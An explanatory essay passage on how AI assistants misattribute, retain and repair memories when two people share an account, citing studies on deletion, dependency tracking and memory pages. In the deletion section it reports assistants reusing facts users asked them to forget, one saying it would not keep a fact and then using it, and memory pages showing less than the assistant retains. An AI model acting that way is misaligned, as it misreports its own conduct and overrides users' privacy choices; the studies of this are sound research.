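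Computing time has been the main practical obstacle to these methods, and McVeigh (2017) says in *Practical Bayesian Inference for Record Linkage* that it severely limits their use. A household is a much smaller problem than a census. Twenty uncertain entries and two people still allow about a million combinations, but a few hundred random samples would usually be enough. An assistant could copy the simplest part of the idea by storing "probably Jonas, 70%" with an entry instead of just a name. The language model would still have to take that probability into account, and agents have sometimes followed preferences that were clearly labelled as another person's.

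### Why deleting one entry is not enough

Suppose Mara finds the marathon entry in her list of memories and deletes it. The chat it came from is still there, along with any replies and summaries the assistant wrote while the entry was stored.

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) shows that facts can persist after users try to remove them, with examples from three products. ChatGPT mentioned a fact again right after the user asked it to forget that fact. Copilot removed a fact from its saved memories and said it would not keep it, then used it again because it was still in the chat history. In Gemini, a user deleted the messages that mentioned living in Paris, but the remaining replies still revealed the location.

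Her remedy is to record which messages the model had in front of it each time it wrote something. If *m* is a message, the set of things to remove is

Dep(*m*) = {*m*} ∪ Dep(*m*′) for every *m*′ that the model wrote with *m* in view.

The definition is recursive, so it also covers replies based on other replies. It is deliberately strict, so a reply is removed even if *m* did not affect it. To keep the set small, Ohrimenko's system shows the model only the five most relevant earlier messages.

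She tested the system on 100 invented people and asked it to forget one fact about each. Afterwards it correctly answered 2.5% of the questions about those facts and all the questions about the others. Models given the full history and plainly told to forget those facts still correctly answered at least 96% of the questions about them. Deleting whatever matched a search for similar text also worked poorly. In a smaller test, a search broad enough to remove the unwanted facts also removed so much else that accuracy on the remaining facts fell from 100% to 26%. She used small, older models, but a stronger model would probably be better at piecing together a fact from what was left.

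Summaries make deletion harder because each one draws on so many messages. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) gives the example of a door code that survives in a stored fact, a daily summary and a profile after the user has deleted the original message. In its tests, a small language model copied 14 of 35 planted secrets word for word into later memories. The paper's system therefore destroys everything derived from a deleted message, but forgetting 1% of the messages erased 74.8% of the derived memories. A summary based on 137 messages, for instance, has only a 25% chance (0.99¹³⁷) of drawing on none of the deleted ones.

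Ohrimenko suggests rewriting an affected summary from the remaining messages. This keeps more of the memory, but it works only if the assistant has recorded which messages went into the summary. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that passing deletions on to derived copies is among the least developed parts of agent memory.

Corrections are harder than deletions because the assistant has to stop using the old fact and also update whatever depended on it. *HEAMS* tested both on four memory systems and on a model that kept the whole history. The best system carried out 47% of deletion requests, the next best 19% and the others none. No system carried out more than 3.7% of the corrections. The researchers connected the systems through a common interface that may have left out some of their features, so the companies' own versions could do better.

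### Separating Mara's profile from Jonas's

The assistant recorded the marathon under Mara because it assumed that everything was about her while she was logged in. Deleting the record would remove the error from her profile, but it would also lose information that Jonas's assistant could use. If both of them agree, it is better to move the record to his profile. The table shows what the assistant needs to have stored to do that.

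| Item | Date | Based on | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Question about marathon shoes for flat feet | 2 October | | Change the owner to Jonas |
| 2. Request for a cake recipe, "I'm allergic to nuts" | 5 October | | Keep |
| 3. Question about cheap hostels | 9 October | | Keep |
| 4. Memory: "Has flat feet, running a marathon in April" | 2 October | 1 | Move to Jonas |
| 5. Summary: "Sporty, travels cheaply, can't eat nuts" | 10 October | 2, 3, 4 | Write again from 2 and 3 |
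| 6. Holiday plan with flat running routes | 16 October | 5 and Mara's request | Withdraw and offer a new plan |

Once Mara says that item 1 isn't hers, the assistant can follow the third column forward to items 4, 5 and 6. A search for "marathon" would have found item 4 but missed "sporty" in the summary. The assistant also has to write the new summary before the new holiday plan, which depends on it. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) enforces this kind of order by releasing a repaired item only when the repaired items it depends on are ready.

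Timestamps help find other mistakes. If Jonas asked about shoes at 8:10 in the evening, a question about knee pain at 8:14 is probably his as well. The reason for the original link is also worth storing. Entries that the assistant assigned to Mara only because of the login are worth rechecking, but those she confirmed herself probably aren't. EvoSpeakerMem, the voice assistant built by Zhang and colleagues, already passes the transcript, the assigned speaker and the time to its memory. That is most of the information needed to separate the users' entries later, as long as the memory also records what it derives from each transcript.

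The assistant also has to remember the correction, or it may read the old chat again and recreate the entry. A note that the message of 2 October isn't Mara's is enough, without any details about Jonas's feet.

Such a repair has limits. If Mara deleted her old chats for privacy, the assistant has nothing left to rewrite the summary from. It also can't repair anything outside its memory, so if it booked the hotel near the starting line, someone has to cancel the booking. A table like this one also assumes a complete record of sources. In *AfterDeleteBench* (2026), following such a record removed every trace of the deleted information that the test looked for, but the researchers had designed the test to have a complete record. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes how reliably real systems can track such connections as an open question.

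### What users can see and change

Usually the user has to start the correction by spotting an entry that isn't theirs. Grush (August 2026) described in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time* how ChatGPT users can open a list of memories and delete single entries or clear everything. Gemini had largely replaced its list with an activity log, though Google began rolling out an editable summary in November. According to Ohrimenko, Gemini users can delete a single message from a chat, while ChatGPT users have to delete the whole chat. In ChatGPT, Mara would therefore lose her own questions along with Jonas's if both were in one chat.

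The visible list may not contain everything. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested five assistants in June and July 2026. They told each one 83 personal details about an invented user over many chats, and did the same for a second. They compared what the memory page showed with what the assistant revealed when asked about each detail, then deleted all memories and chats and asked again.

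| Assistant | Details shown on the memory page | Details revealed when asked | Direct questions that still revealed a detail after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 71% | 27% |
| Replika | 39% | 48% | 13% |
| Claude | 25% | 25% | 1% |
| Copilot | 0% | 35% | 24% |
| Gemini | 0% | 30% | 0% |

Some of the answers after deletion could be lucky guesses, although the researchers chose unusual details to make this less likely. The study used only two invented users, so the exact figures aren't very reliable, but the differences between products are large. Claude's page left almost nothing out, so a complete list is possible. Jarin and colleagues also point out that information that survives deletion may still reach other users of a shared account.

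Users need a good list of what the assistant remembers, because asking it can miss details. When asked the general question "what do you remember about me?", ChatGPT gave only 31% of the details, fewer than its memory page showed.

People also have to know that there is something to check. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) confirms that ChatGPT saves nearly all memories without being asked. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), Zhang, Ma and colleagues interviewed 18 people in China, mostly students. Some believed that the assistant forgot everything when they closed a chat. One had turned memory on but never opened the page for managing it, and another doubted that deleting an entry removed it from the company's database. Several wanted to approve new memories before the assistant saved them, or to see which memory had shaped an answer.

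That last idea would help most with misattribution. Mara is unlikely to read hundreds of entries, but she would probably notice a line under her holiday plan that read "because you're running a marathon in April". None of these studies planted another person's details in a real user's memory to see whether the user would find them, so it is unclear how many would.

### Whether better attribution means more surveillance

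Many of these remedies need more information about who is using the assistant. To detect that Jonas has taken over from Mara, software needs a stored profile of her writing style, which could also identify her in places where she would rather be anonymous.

This is a realistic worry. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, studied people who hide their identity from an AI company by sending messages through a service that removes names and addresses. Using earlier chats from the same people, they correctly matched at least one anonymous conversation for 50–75% of a small group of software developers and for up to about 10% of general chatbot users. They set the method to wrongly match no more than 10% of the people who weren't in the earlier records. Rewriting the messages to disguise their style made little difference. Lermen,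 Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, built an agent that could identify users of the forum Hacker News from their pseudonymous profiles, a task that would take a human investigator hours.

Someone trying to unmask Mara needs only one match among all her conversations, while an assistant that sorts messages by writing style has to be right nearly every time. Style analysis can therefore threaten her anonymity long before it is accurate enough to keep Jonas's questions out of her profile. For now, the privacy risk of constantly analysing everyone's style seems to outweigh the benefit.

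Telling users apart can also expose one user's information to another. In *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026), models that had access to several users' profiles were better at identifying whom a conversation was about, but they also used more details that nobody had mentioned in it. Correcting a wrong link can expose information too. If the assistant shows Mara messages of uncertain authorship and asks which are hers, she may read what Jonas wrote on the night he felt he couldn't go on.

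But much of the work doesn't require the assistant to identify anyone. To keep two people's tastes apart, it only needs to know that they are different people, whom it could label "user A" and "user B". Recording where each entry came from requires no new information about the user, although it does require keeping the old messages. An assistant can also decline to save a personal fact when it isn't sure whose it is, or ask who the shoes are for without keeping a sample of anyone's style. Stronger identification makes sense before making a payment or releasing medical details, when a mistake would do more harm and the user already expects a check.
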